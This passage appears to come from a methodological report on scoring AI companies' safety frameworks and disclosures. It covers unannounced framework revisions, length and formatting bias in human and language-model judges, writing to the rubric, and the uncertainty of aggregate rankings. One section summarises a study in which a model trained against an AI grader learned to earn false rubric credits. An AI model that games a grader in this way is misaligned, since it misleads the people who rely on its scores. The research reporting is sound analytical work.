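Another option, which takes less work, is to link the two editions through the unchanged fields, as exam boards do when they repeat some questions from an earlier test. Wan and colleagues examined how companies' answers to the nine unchanged fields had changed, mainly to find examples of progress and regression. Nine fields are too few for a reliable link, because one changed code moves a company's score on them by 11 points. If a fifth of the codes change between years, independently and in either direction, the change in one company's score has a 95% margin of error of about 29 points. The average change across all nine companies has a margin of about 10 points, which is larger than the 6.1-point fall that the link is meant to explain.

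The nine unchanged fields may also be unrepresentative, because the team kept fields that still worked and rewrote those that were too vague or no longer covered current practice. A scorer who plans to revise a codebook should keep perhaps 30 fields unchanged, drawn from every subject, and score both the old and new versions of the rest for one year.

### Changes that developers do not announce

Developers revise their safety frameworks repeatedly, so a scorer can compare versions directly. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu measured how much of the change between versions a reader could learn from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or blog post.

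Zhu catalogued 43 framework versions and 9 related documents from the twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Seven of these developers had released at least two labeled versions, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 12 of the pairs, eight with a changelog or announcement from the developer and four from xAI, which published no account of its changes. Anthropic had issued redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit, for five of the seven untraced pairs.

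The unit of analysis is a commitment, meaning any statement that commits the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger or threshold, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what happens as a result. Zhu also counts newly added commitments as material changes. Each change then falls into one of three groups:

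- **Announced.** Meta's changelog states that its measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced.** Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader learns the subject but not the direction.
- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. Only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remains, and none of the changelog's twelve items mentions the change.

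The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

The eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 252/392, or 64% (95% interval, 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which leaves them out, is 118/392, or 30% (26% to 35%). The lenient rate is more useful to someone who uses a changelog to find passages to reread, and the strict rate to someone who relies on the changelog instead of rereading. The gap between the rates depends on the "partly announced" code, which Zhu and the language models that checked the coding often applied differently.

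| Revision | Items in account | Words in account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 11 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 3 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 12 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 3 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
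| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 7 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 6 | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 3 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Developers that listed more separate changes tended to have lower strict rates (rank correlation −0.58). The correlation with the account's length in words was weaker, at −0.24. Zhu concludes that itemizing changes matters more than writing at length, but acknowledges that eight pairs cannot give a precise estimate. With so few pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation only if a rank correlation is stronger than about 0.7 in either direction.

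Zhu's own example also weakens the case. Microsoft listed six items for 21 changes and OpenAI listed twelve for 42, the same ratio, yet their strict rates were 86% and 57%. Across all eight pairs, the correlation between the strict rate and the number of items per change is only −0.13. Better evidence comes from a redlined Anthropic revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, which Zhu traced separately. The redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history omitted or only partly announced two of them.

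### Whether the frameworks are getting weaker

Across all 12 pairs, including xAI's, 75% (230 of 306) of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If a change made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu coded it as weakened. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the share to 70%.

The choice of denominator has a larger effect. The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as changes, about 48% of changes weaken a framework, and a small majority add or strengthen something. A third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 revision alone, and a new promise about governance does not make up for a dropped promise to pause training. Still, the claim that three-quarters of changes weakened the frameworks is accurate only for changes to existing commitments.

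Under the strict rate, developers failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings but only 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient rate, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention the subject of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one, but less likely to make the direction of the change clear. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, but announced only that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu does not infer that developers meant to hide anything.

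### Counting sections instead of commitments

The silent revision rate also depends on what counts as one change. Zhu grouped the 392 changes by framework section, which gave 170 units. This lowered the strict rate from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%.

Part of the drop comes from the rule for combining changes. Zhu counted a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. If a section has five material changes and the changelog describes one, the strict rate for that section is 80% when each change counts separately and 0% when the section counts once. If a section instead counts as silent when more than half of its changes are silent, the overall strict rate is 58%.

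The right figure depends on the purpose. A company that relies on a particular commitment needs the rate for commitments, while a reader deciding which parts of a framework to reread can use the rate for sections. But a scorer must use the same unit every year. If a developer split one long promise into three short ones, its count of changes could triple even though the content hardly changed.

### Legal duties on revision

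Under SB 53 (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The public text may therefore describe rules that the company changed up to 30 days earlier.

According to Zhu, signatories of the EU Code must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must also send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

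Neither set of rules requires a developer to list every commitment it changed. A company could comply with a general statement like Microsoft's, under which changes count as only partly announced. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. The AI Office already receives the updated frameworks, so it could calculate a silent revision rate for every signatory without a new law.

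The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterward. There are too few revisions, and the mix of companies differs too much between the two groups, to conclude that the law failed. Two of the later revisions, by Microsoft and Naver, have high rates, and neither company has an earlier revision to compare with.

### Version records and re-scoring

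A scorer should attach each score to a saved file, not only to a company or version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework, for example, originally covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In March 2025, Meta replaced it with a text that covered only models that exceed them. Two coders who both read "version 1.1" could therefore have read different commitments.

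The following routine should catch most of these problems:

1. Download each document every month and compare its checksum with that of the saved copy, even if the version label is the same.
2. If the checksum has changed, use a program to compare the full texts. The changelog is not enough, since developers did not mention 30% of material changes even in general terms.
3. Recode every field whose supporting passage has changed. If the developer has added text, also recode the fields that scored zero.
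4. Recode a few unchanged fields at the same time, to check whether the coder has become stricter or more lenient.
5. Keep the old score, with the dates on which its text was current, and publish the new one beside it.

After a major rewrite, recoding the whole document is simpler. For example, SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but only 9 of that version's 69 commitments remained in version 3.0 without a material change.

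If the codebook has changed too, the scorer should code at least one earlier year's documents under both the old and new rules before publishing a trend. The scorer should include only companies scored in every year of the trend and report new companies separately.

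## Checking whether longer documents score higher

Two developers can disclose the same facts, one in a 10-page model card and the other in a 200-page system card, and receive different scores. The length effect is the part of a score that comes from the amount of text rather than what the text discloses. It favors developers that have the resources to publish a lot and those that pad their documents.

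### How length raises a score

A longer document gives the coder more chances to credit something by mistake. Suppose a coder checks every passage against a field that the developer does not disclose, and wrongly accepts 0.2% of the passages. One accepted passage is enough for a credit, so if the mistakes are independent, the chance of a false credit over n passages is:

chance of a false credit = 1 − 0.998^n

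| Passages in the document | Chance of crediting an undisclosed field | Expected score of a developer that discloses 40 of 100 fields |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.5% | 46 |
| 110 | 20% | 52 |
| 500 | 63% | 78 |

The last two rows use document lengths close to those of real documents. At 140 words per passage, the risk factors in Meta's S-1 fill about 110 passages and those in Anthropic's fill about 500. To keep false credits at 5% over 500 passages, the coder could wrongly accept only about one passage in 10,000.

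In practice, coders' mistakes are probably not independent, because developers repeat themselves and a coder who rejects a sentence once will usually reject it again. If the 500 passages behave like 100 independent ones, the chance of a false credit falls to 18%. Length can also lower a score, because coders overlook more real disclosures in a long document.

Scoring a developer by its best passage has a similar effect on scales with several levels. *ES-Trace*, for example, keeps the highest score that any document earns. Under such a rule, a coder has ten chances to overrate a statement that a developer makes in ten places.

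The wording of some scales rewards length. Stelling and colleagues describe a score of 75% on the SaferAI scale as "well addressed with substantial detail", 90% as having "comprehensive detail", and 100% as having "exceptional depth". A coder could reasonably score a framework that describes a commitment in three pages higher than one that makes the same commitment in a paragraph.

Human coders may also be swayed by length. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human scores on one set of student essays had a correlation of 0.71 with essay length, and a language model's scores were less closely related to length. On another set, the model's scores were more closely related to length than the human scores were. Longer essays may be better, so the 0.71 correlation does not show how much length itself raised the scores.

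### Length preference in language-model judges

Early evidence came from AlpacaEval, a chatbot test in which GPT-4 Turbo judged whether a model's answers were better than a baseline's. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked one model for concise answers and then for as much detail as possible, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. They used a regression to estimate how often each model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and brought the ranking of models closer to one based on human votes. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length could still move another model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29%.

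More recent tests show that judges differ. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but not really better. A score of +1 would mean a judge always preferred the longer answer, and −1 always the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
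| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could easily be due to chance. Soumik also cut 25 good answers short, and all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. A judge can therefore penalize missing content and still reward padding. All five models are now old, so a scorer should test the model in use.

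Formatting had a larger effect than length for every judge except Llama. Four of the five judges, all but GPT-4o, strongly preferred answers formatted with markdown (headings, lists and bold type) to plain prose with the same content. In a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A scorer testing whether length affects scores should therefore keep the formatting the same.

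Length seems to matter less when judges apply explicit criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 exam questions and grade the answers. On a typical question, longer answers scored higher, with a rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the judge. But Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's, and the two models' average scores were almost equal (0.868 and 0.875 of full marks). Lin concludes that longer answers to a question score higher because they cover more of the criteria, which is plausible. With only two models, though, a reward for length could have hidden a real difference in quality.

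In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied length directly. They asked two models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to 406 medical cases, and an AI grader checked each answer against criteria written by physicians. Scores rose by 5.8% of full marks for every extra 1,000 characters. The researchers point out that asking for detail also changes what a model says, so this figure includes credit for real additions. When they adjusted ten models' scores for length, the ranking stayed the same on one set of cases and changed in a few places on another.

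### How closely chat answers resemble disclosures

Judging which of two chat answers is better requires an overall impression, which length and formatting can influence, whereas coding a disclosure means checking whether a document meets a stated condition. Zhao and colleagues' criterion-by-criterion grading is a closer match to disclosure coding.

Lin's results offer limited reassurance about scoring disclosures, because the judges had an official answer for 16 of the 24 questions. Someone coding a safety framework has criteria but no official answer showing what the company really does. On a subset of the questions, removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 7.4% of full marks and made the judges agree much less.

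Disclosures are also far longer than chat answers. A 200-page system card has about 500,000 characters, and at Zhao and colleagues' rate for chat answers, that length would add 29 times the maximum score. A scorer therefore has to measure the length effect on disclosure documents.

### Quantity and quality in company reports

Accounting research shows that reports can grow without becoming more informative. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined US companies' annual filings from 1996 to 2013. The filings became longer, more repetitive and less specific, with more boilerplate and a smaller proportion of hard information. New accounting and securities rules accounted for most of the added length. AI laws could have a similar effect if companies respond to each requirement by adding more general statements.

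More disclosure does not necessarily help raters agree either. *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) examined ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance performance. Companies that disclosed more received more conflicting ratings, and this also happened when new rules forced companies to disclose. Raters disagreed more about outcomes than about policies, and disclosure seemed to widen that gap.

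Those raters were judging performance, which requires more interpretation than checking whether a document names its outside testers. But assigning levels such as SaferAI's requires interpretation too. Scorers should therefore calculate coder agreement separately for long and short documents, because high overall agreement may come mostly from the short ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that AI-written model cards with more fields filled in did not always get higher quality ratings. Cards by Google's Gemma 3 27B filled 73% of the fields in the reference cards and earned an average quality rating of 3.94 out of 5 from AI judges. GPT-5-Mini's cards filled only 22% but earned 4.28. When people rated drafts and edited cards, the unedited drafts came last, and these were the longest ones available. The instructions to raters favored concise text, and editing also removed mistakes, so length alone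 may not explain the low ratings.

### Four tests for a length effect

A scorer can run these tests on about 20 documents, using the same codebook and coders as for the published scores.

| Test | What should happen | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Add boilerplate | Scores stay the same | Zeros turn into credits, or levels rise |
| Replace specifics with generalities of equal length | Scores fall | Scores stay the same |
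| Condense the text without losing facts | Scores stay the same | Scores fall |
| Plot score against length within each document type | Depends on what the documents disclose | A steep slope, which calls for the other tests |

Boilerplate added to test the effect of length should sound relevant, as in "Independent evaluation is essential before any powerful model is released", because a scorer will easily ignore text on another subject. A person must first confirm that the boilerplate discloses nothing the fields cover. The scorer should also re-score the unchanged documents, since some codes will change by chance.

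Suppose 20 system cards each have 60 fields that a person has confirmed as undisclosed. The scorer adds 50 passages to each card, and 48 of the 1,200 fields change from zero to credit, beyond the number that change from re-scoring alone. That is 4% of the fields, or a false-match rate of about 0.08% per passage. If the errors are independent, adding 500 such passages would falsely credit about a third of the undisclosed fields, since 1 − 0.96^10 = 0.34.

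The scorer might replace "Two outside laboratories tested a near-final version of the model for biological and cyber risks in March, two months before release" with a general sentence of the same number of words, such as "Experienced specialists in several relevant fields have contributed valuable perspectives on the potential risks of our models throughout the development process." The new sentence mentions neither an outside party nor a test, so a field on outside testing before release should change from 1 to 0. If it doesn't, the coder is probably responding to the topic or the amount of text.

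One way to check is for a person to cut a document by half, confirm that every fact relevant to a field remains, and have it scored again. If a score falls, the scorer should look at the passage that originally earned the credit, because it may have been boilerplate that deserved none. If a score rises, that suggests the scorer overlooked a disclosure in the longer version.

Human coders will remember a document they have already scored, so different people should code the original and altered versions. The scorer should assign the versions at random.

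Plotting scores against document length is the easiest test to run but the hardest to interpret. In *ES-Trace*, technical papers averaged 2.47 out of 5 and model cards, which are shorter, averaged 1.77. A plot that combined the two would therefore show longer documents scoring higher even if length made no difference within either type. With only twelve safety frameworks, the correlation must exceed about 0.58 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A flat line does not rule out a length effect either, because longer documents might disclose less but receive enough false credits to offset the difference.

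### Comparing the remedies

Requiring specific evidence reduces false matches. A sentence about "working with experts" can count as outside testing under a loose rule, but not under one that requires an outside party, a test and a date. The five questions in *ES-Trace* also limit how much vague text can raise a score, because repeating a general statement does not answer the later questions.

Quotations help if someone checks them separately from the document. A second coder who sees only the quoted passage, its heading and the codebook entry can't be influenced by the rest of the document. If this coder rejects 90% of false matches, the false-match rate in the first example falls from 0.2% to 0.02% per passage. A 500-passage document then has a 9.5% chance of a false credit on each undisclosed field, the same as a 50-passage document without the second check. The second check can't recover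 missed disclosures, so fields scored zero still need to be searched.

Capping how much text is scored is a cruder approach, because a scorer who reads only the first 50 pages would miss a disclosure on page 60. Letting each developer nominate up to three passages per field is fairer, because it limits how much the scorer has to judge without penalizing long documents. But it depends on developers cooperating, and someone still has to search the documents of those that don't.

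Statistical adjustment changes the total without correcting any individual code. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with grading criteria, has a simple version. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the formula is:

adjusted score = score − c × (characters in the answer − 2,000)

The constant c sets the penalty, which differs between two versions of the test. For every 1,000 characters above 2,000, an answer loses 2.9 points out of 100 on HealthBench Professional and 7.8 on HealthBench Hard.

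The choice of length-penalty constant can decide which model scores higher. On HealthBench Hard, the medical model KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25 and GPT-5.6-sol has 41. KMed-31B's answers average about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700, which implies scores of roughly 42 and 39 before the adjustment. The adjustment moves KMed-31B from about 3 points ahead to 16 behind. With the smaller penalty from HealthBench Professional, it would be about 4 behind.

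### Longer documents often do disclose more

The main objection to adjusting for length is that disclosing more facts takes more words. In *ES-Trace*, technical papers scored 1.88 on emissions and model cards scored 0.19, because the papers often contained emissions information that the cards lacked. Penalizing the papers for their length would remove part of a real difference in disclosure.

Suppose one developer discloses 30 fields in 100 passages, another discloses 50 fields in 300 passages, and the coders make no mistakes. A regression on these two documents would estimate 10 more points for every 100 additional passages. Adjusting the scores to the same document length would make them equal and remove a 20-point difference in what the public can learn.

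Adjusting for length is poorly suited to a count of disclosed facts. Dubois and colleagues try to remove the influence of length from judgments of quality, which makes sense if a model can pad an answer without improving it. If a scorer adjusts for length anyway, the rate should come from the boilerplate test, in which only the amount of text changes, because a slope from comparing different developers also includes the effect of what they disclosed. Even the boilerplate rate applies only to undisclosed fields, so subtracting the same number of points per page would overcorrect the score of a developer that discloses almost everything. It is better to find and remove the false credits, and to publish any length-adjusted totals beside the originals.

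### Writing to the rubric

Developers who know the codebook can write documents to fit it. This is often good, because a company that adds its testers' names to earn a point has told the public something new. Such additions may partly explain why companies that write their own reports score higher. Writing to fit the codebook is a problem when the text earns a point without providing the information the field is meant to record.

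In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in AI training. They trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions, rewarding it whenever another model, the grader, judged that an answer met a listed criterion. Three stronger models then checked the criteria the grader had marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

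The false credits fell into three groups of similar size, and each has an equivalent in disclosure scoring:

- **Part of a requirement (36%).** A grader accepts an answer that meets only some of the conditions, such as outside testing with no sign that it happened before release.
- **Something left unstated (35%).** The grader fills in a missing fact, for example by assuming that "our testing partners" are independent.
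- **A near match (29%).** The text is on the right topic but makes a different claim, such as praising outside testing in general.

Better grading did not fully solve the problem. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without them preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A codebook that gives points only for including information can push developers in the same direction, because they lose no points for burying a fact in 100 pages of general statements.

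A developer can run a published scoring prompt on successive drafts until the score rises, even though it does not get thousands of training rounds. Keeping the codebook secret would prevent this but also stop outsiders from checking the scores. A scorer can instead publish the codebook, use a different model for the final coding, and have people check the passages that earned new points.

Writing to a rubric can also make text shorter. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that training a medical model with its rubric reduced the average answer from 683 to 364 tokens, although the researchers warn that short answers can exploit a rubric too. People may also tailor their text to a length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical AI system whose developers added length targets to its instructions because HealthBench Professional penalizes long answers. The average answer fell from 4,383 to 2,789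 characters, which would add 4.7 points even if the content earned the same credit as before.

When a disclosure document has been revised, scorers can check whether its score rose without the document becoming more informative. They can ask a few readers who have not seen the codebook to compare the old and new versions and list what they learned from the new one that was not in the old one. If the score rose by 10 points and the lists are nearly empty, the scorer should reread the passages that earned those points and tighten the codebook fields they satisfied.

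## Combining fields into totals and ranks

A scorer has to choose a rule for combining codes into a ranking. The rule determines how far a good disclosure on one subject can make up for a missing one on another, and two reasonable rules can rank the same companies differently.

### Sums, averages and minimum rules

The simplest way to combine fields is to add up their points. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives one point for each of 100 fields, so a company that says nothing about its energy use can make up the point by describing its bug bounty. A subject's weight therefore depends on how many fields it is split into. The 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, has 12 fields on how companies acquire training data and three on how they process it, so acquisition counts four times as much.

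With a weighted average, the scorer directly sets how much each part counts. Stelling and colleagues weight their criteria by how much they think each one matters for managing risk, then give the four dimensions of their assessment 25% each. Despite the equal weights, risk governance influences the ranking more than risk analysis does, because the twelve companies' scores range from 7% to 49% on governance but only from 5% to 28% on analysis.

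Sums and averages let strengths offset weaknesses, while a minimum rule sets the total to the company's lowest score. A minimum rule makes sense when one gap makes the other strengths useless, as when a framework has precise danger thresholds but gives nobody the authority to act on them. But a single coding error, such as a missed disclosure, can determine the total. Applied to the Index's 100 yes-or-no fields, the rule would also give every company zero, including IBM with its 95 points, so it is better suited to a few broad dimensions. The geometric mean, which multiplies four scores and takes the fourth root, is a compromise that penalizes uneven scores without ignoring the higher ones.

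A maximum rule lets companies reach the same goal in different ways. Stelling and colleagues use one for some criteria, so a company can get full marks for evaluations by outside parties even if its own evaluations are weak.

They also take the highest score that any company earned on each criterion and combine these into a "peer ceiling" of 54%, meant to show what the industry could already achieve. The highest of twelve scores tends to be one that the coder set too high. If all twelve companies deserved the same score on a criterion and the coder's scores were typically off by 16 points, the highest would be about 26 points too high on average. The true ceiling is therefore probably somewhat below 54%.

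### How one weight changes SaferAI's ranking

The next table applies three rules to the top five companies in SaferAI's assessment. The dimension scores are for risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance, in that order.

| Company | Dimension scores (%) | Average of four | Average without governance | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26, 21, 41, 49 | 34 | 29.3 | 21 |
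| OpenAI | 32, 28, 38, 35 | 33 | 32.7 | 28 |
| G42 | 17, 18, 24, 38 | 24 | 19.7 | 17 |
| Meta | 23, 27, 20, 15 | 21 | 23.3 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 22, 21, 27, 12 | 20 | 23.3 | 12 |

Anthropic leads only because of its governance score. Without that dimension, OpenAI moves ahead by more than three points, and G42 falls from third to fifth. Dropping governance entirely would be an odd choice for most readers, but a much smaller change also puts OpenAI ahead: weighting governance below about 19%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally. OpenAI also leads on the geometric mean, by 33.0 to 32.4.

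Some conclusions hold under any weighting of the dimensions. OpenAI scores higher than nine of the other eleven companies on all four dimensions, so no choice of weights could put any of those nine above it. Similarly, Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI earned only two points on the Transparency Index that Anthropic did not, for its bug bounty and its data retention policy. Anthropic's total of 46 and OpenAI's total of 35 imply that Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI did not. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if those two fields outweighed the other 13 combined. Scorers should look for such comparisons before arguing about weights.

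### Why sustainability ratings disagree

The best evidence on why ratings of the same companies differ comes from finance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies on environmental, social and governance performance, using data from 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99.

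Berg and colleagues separated three sources of disagreement:

- **Scope.** One agency counts lobbying and another does not.
- **Measurement.** Both agencies rate labor practices, but one uses staff turnover and the other uses court cases.
- **Weight.** Both use the same information but disagree about how much it matters.

"Aggregate Confusion", a study of why ESG ratings disagree, sorted the rating agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. It then used regression to estimate the weight each agency gave to each category, which reproduced the original ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%. Having scores and weights in a common form made it possible to divide the disagreement by source. Differences in how agencies measured the same category accounted for 56% of it, differences in which categories they included for 38%, and differences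 in weights for only 6%.

The split depends partly on how broad the categories are. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had nothing in common and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. But the results were similar when they used different categories and when they repeated the analysis with 2017 data.

The study also found that an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. This rater effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. Someone scoring AI companies could make the same mistake by reading an ambiguous sentence more generously when it comes from a company with a good reputation. Hiding company names from coders, where possible, would reduce the risk.

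### Meta and Google DeepMind in four indexes

AI ratings cover too few companies to repeat that regression, but the same three sources help explain why indexes disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind.

| Index | What it measures | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Commitments in safety frameworks | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Actions to reduce extreme risks | 5% | 21% |
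| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Safety practices, as judged by experts | 1.32 (D+) | 2.01 (C) |
| Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosure about a flagship model | 31 | 41 (Google) |

Stelling and colleagues quote AI Lab Watch's score for Google DeepMind as 20%, but an archived page from AI Lab Watch (2025) lists 21%. The page also gives scores and weights for seven categories. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven, so no weighting could put Meta ahead. Weights therefore can't explain why AI Lab Watch and SaferAI disagree.

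Almost half of the 16-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta on AI Lab Watch comes from risk assessment, where they score 29% and 1%. In that category, AI Lab Watch scores whether companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, while SaferAI scores what they commit to in their frameworks. This is a difference in measurement, because both projects assess how companies evaluate risk but use different evidence. Another quarter of the gap comes from safety research, which SaferAI leaves out, so that part is a difference in scope.

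In SaferAI's ratings, Google DeepMind and Meta are so close that the weights affect which ranks higher. Google DeepMind would overtake Meta if risk treatment counted for about a third of the total instead of a quarter. But even if risk treatment were the only dimension, Google DeepMind would lead by just 7 points.

Both results could be right, if Meta wrote more explicit promises while Google DeepMind did more testing and research.

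Credit agencies agree so closely partly because they all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, whereas "safety" has no shared definition. To find out whether two indexes disagree because of poor coding, their teams could exchange a few fields and code the same documents under the same rules. If their codes match, the indexes differ in what they measure. Otherwise, at least one team has a coding problem or the rules are unclear.

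Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, describes its scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". When a reader asked in the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers but considered them much better than nothing. The scores help readers find the categories where companies differ most, but a 3% on one index and a 16% on another are not on the same scale.

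### How far the AI Safety Index's reviewers differ

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. A panel of seven experts gives each company letter grades, with each expert grading only the domains they know. The institute averages the grades within each domain and then across domains.

Readers cannot tell how much the reviewers' grades differ, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Some comments point to disagreement. On whistleblowing, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation. The index has no fixed weights within a domain, so two reviewers could agree on every fact about a company and still give it different grades.

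The gaps between companies are sometimes tiny, as with Z.ai in fifth place at 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud in sixth at 0.87. If five reviewers graded each of the six domains and one of them raised one grade from D to D+, the company's total would rise by 0.3 / (5 × 6) = 0.01, which is the whole gap. The institute could publish the standard deviation of the grades in each domain without revealing who gave which grade.

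The top of the ranking looks more stable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also ranked first, second and third in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 *AI Safety Index*. However, the panel and the indicators have changed little between recent editions, so any bias in them could persist.

### Simulating a range of ranks

A scorer can use simulation to find out how much coding errors and weights affect a ranking:

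1. Add a random error to every company's scores, of the size found by double-coding.
2. Choose a set of weights at random from those that informed readers might reasonably prefer.
3. Recalculate the totals and record each company's rank.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times, and publish the range that contains the middle 90% of each company's ranks.

The next table applies this approach to the twelve companies SaferAI rated. Because Stelling and colleagues do not report agreement between independent coders, the size of the errors is an assumption. If a code is typically off by 16 points, each dimension has about 16 criteria, and the errors are independent, then a dimension score is typically off by 16 / √16 = 4 points. The weights come from nine options: equal weights, doubling the weight of any one dimension, or dropping any one dimension.

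The third column shows the ranks each company gets from the weights alone, without coding errors. The last column includes both weights and coding errors, and shows how often a company would rank above the next one on the list over many runs. The assumptions are simple enough that a formula gives these percentages directly.

| Company | Published score | Ranks under the nine weightings | Runs in which it beats the next company |
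|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1–2 | 61% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 1–2 | Over 99% |
| G42 | 24% | 3–5 | 76% |
| Meta | 21% | 3–6 | 59% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 3–6 | 71% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 4–9 | 56% |
| Amazon | 18% | 6–7 | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | 5–9 | 55% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7–9 | 90% |
| Magic | 11% | 10–11 | 61% |
| Naver | 10% | 10–12 | 75% |
| Cohere | 8% | 11–12 | |

Microsoft and Amazon have the same published score, but Microsoft's rank depends much more on the weights. Microsoft scores 28% on risk treatment and 7% on risk identification, while Amazon's four scores are closer together.

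Real errors may not be independent. If a coder is too generous to one company throughout, as the rater effect suggests, the errors in that company's four dimension scores will not cancel out. In the extreme case where all four errors are identical, the typical error in a company's total doubles from 2 points to 4. With equal weights, OpenAI would then beat G42 in 94% of runs instead of more than 99.9%. A scorer should therefore run the simulation with both independent and shared errors.

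### When to publish bands

If neighboring companies often swap places in the simulation, the scorer should publish bands instead of ranks. One option is to start a new band only where the higher-ranked company stays ahead of the next one in at least 90% of runs. In the SaferAI example, this gives three bands: Anthropic and OpenAI, the seven companies from G42 to NVIDIA, and the last three. The boundary between NVIDIA and Magic barely meets this rule, and a 95% cutoff would remove it. The scorer should choose the cutoff before seeing the results.

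Bands can hide real differences. G42 beats NVIDIA in more than 99% of runs, yet both are in the middle band because no two neighboring companies between them are far enough apart to split it. Publishing each company's range of ranks beside its band avoids this problem. Readers choosing between two companies also need to know how often one beats the other.

Bands based on uncertainty are better than fixed grade boundaries. OpenAI's score in the AI Safety Index fell only slightly, from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, but this took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The July edition lists the new grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

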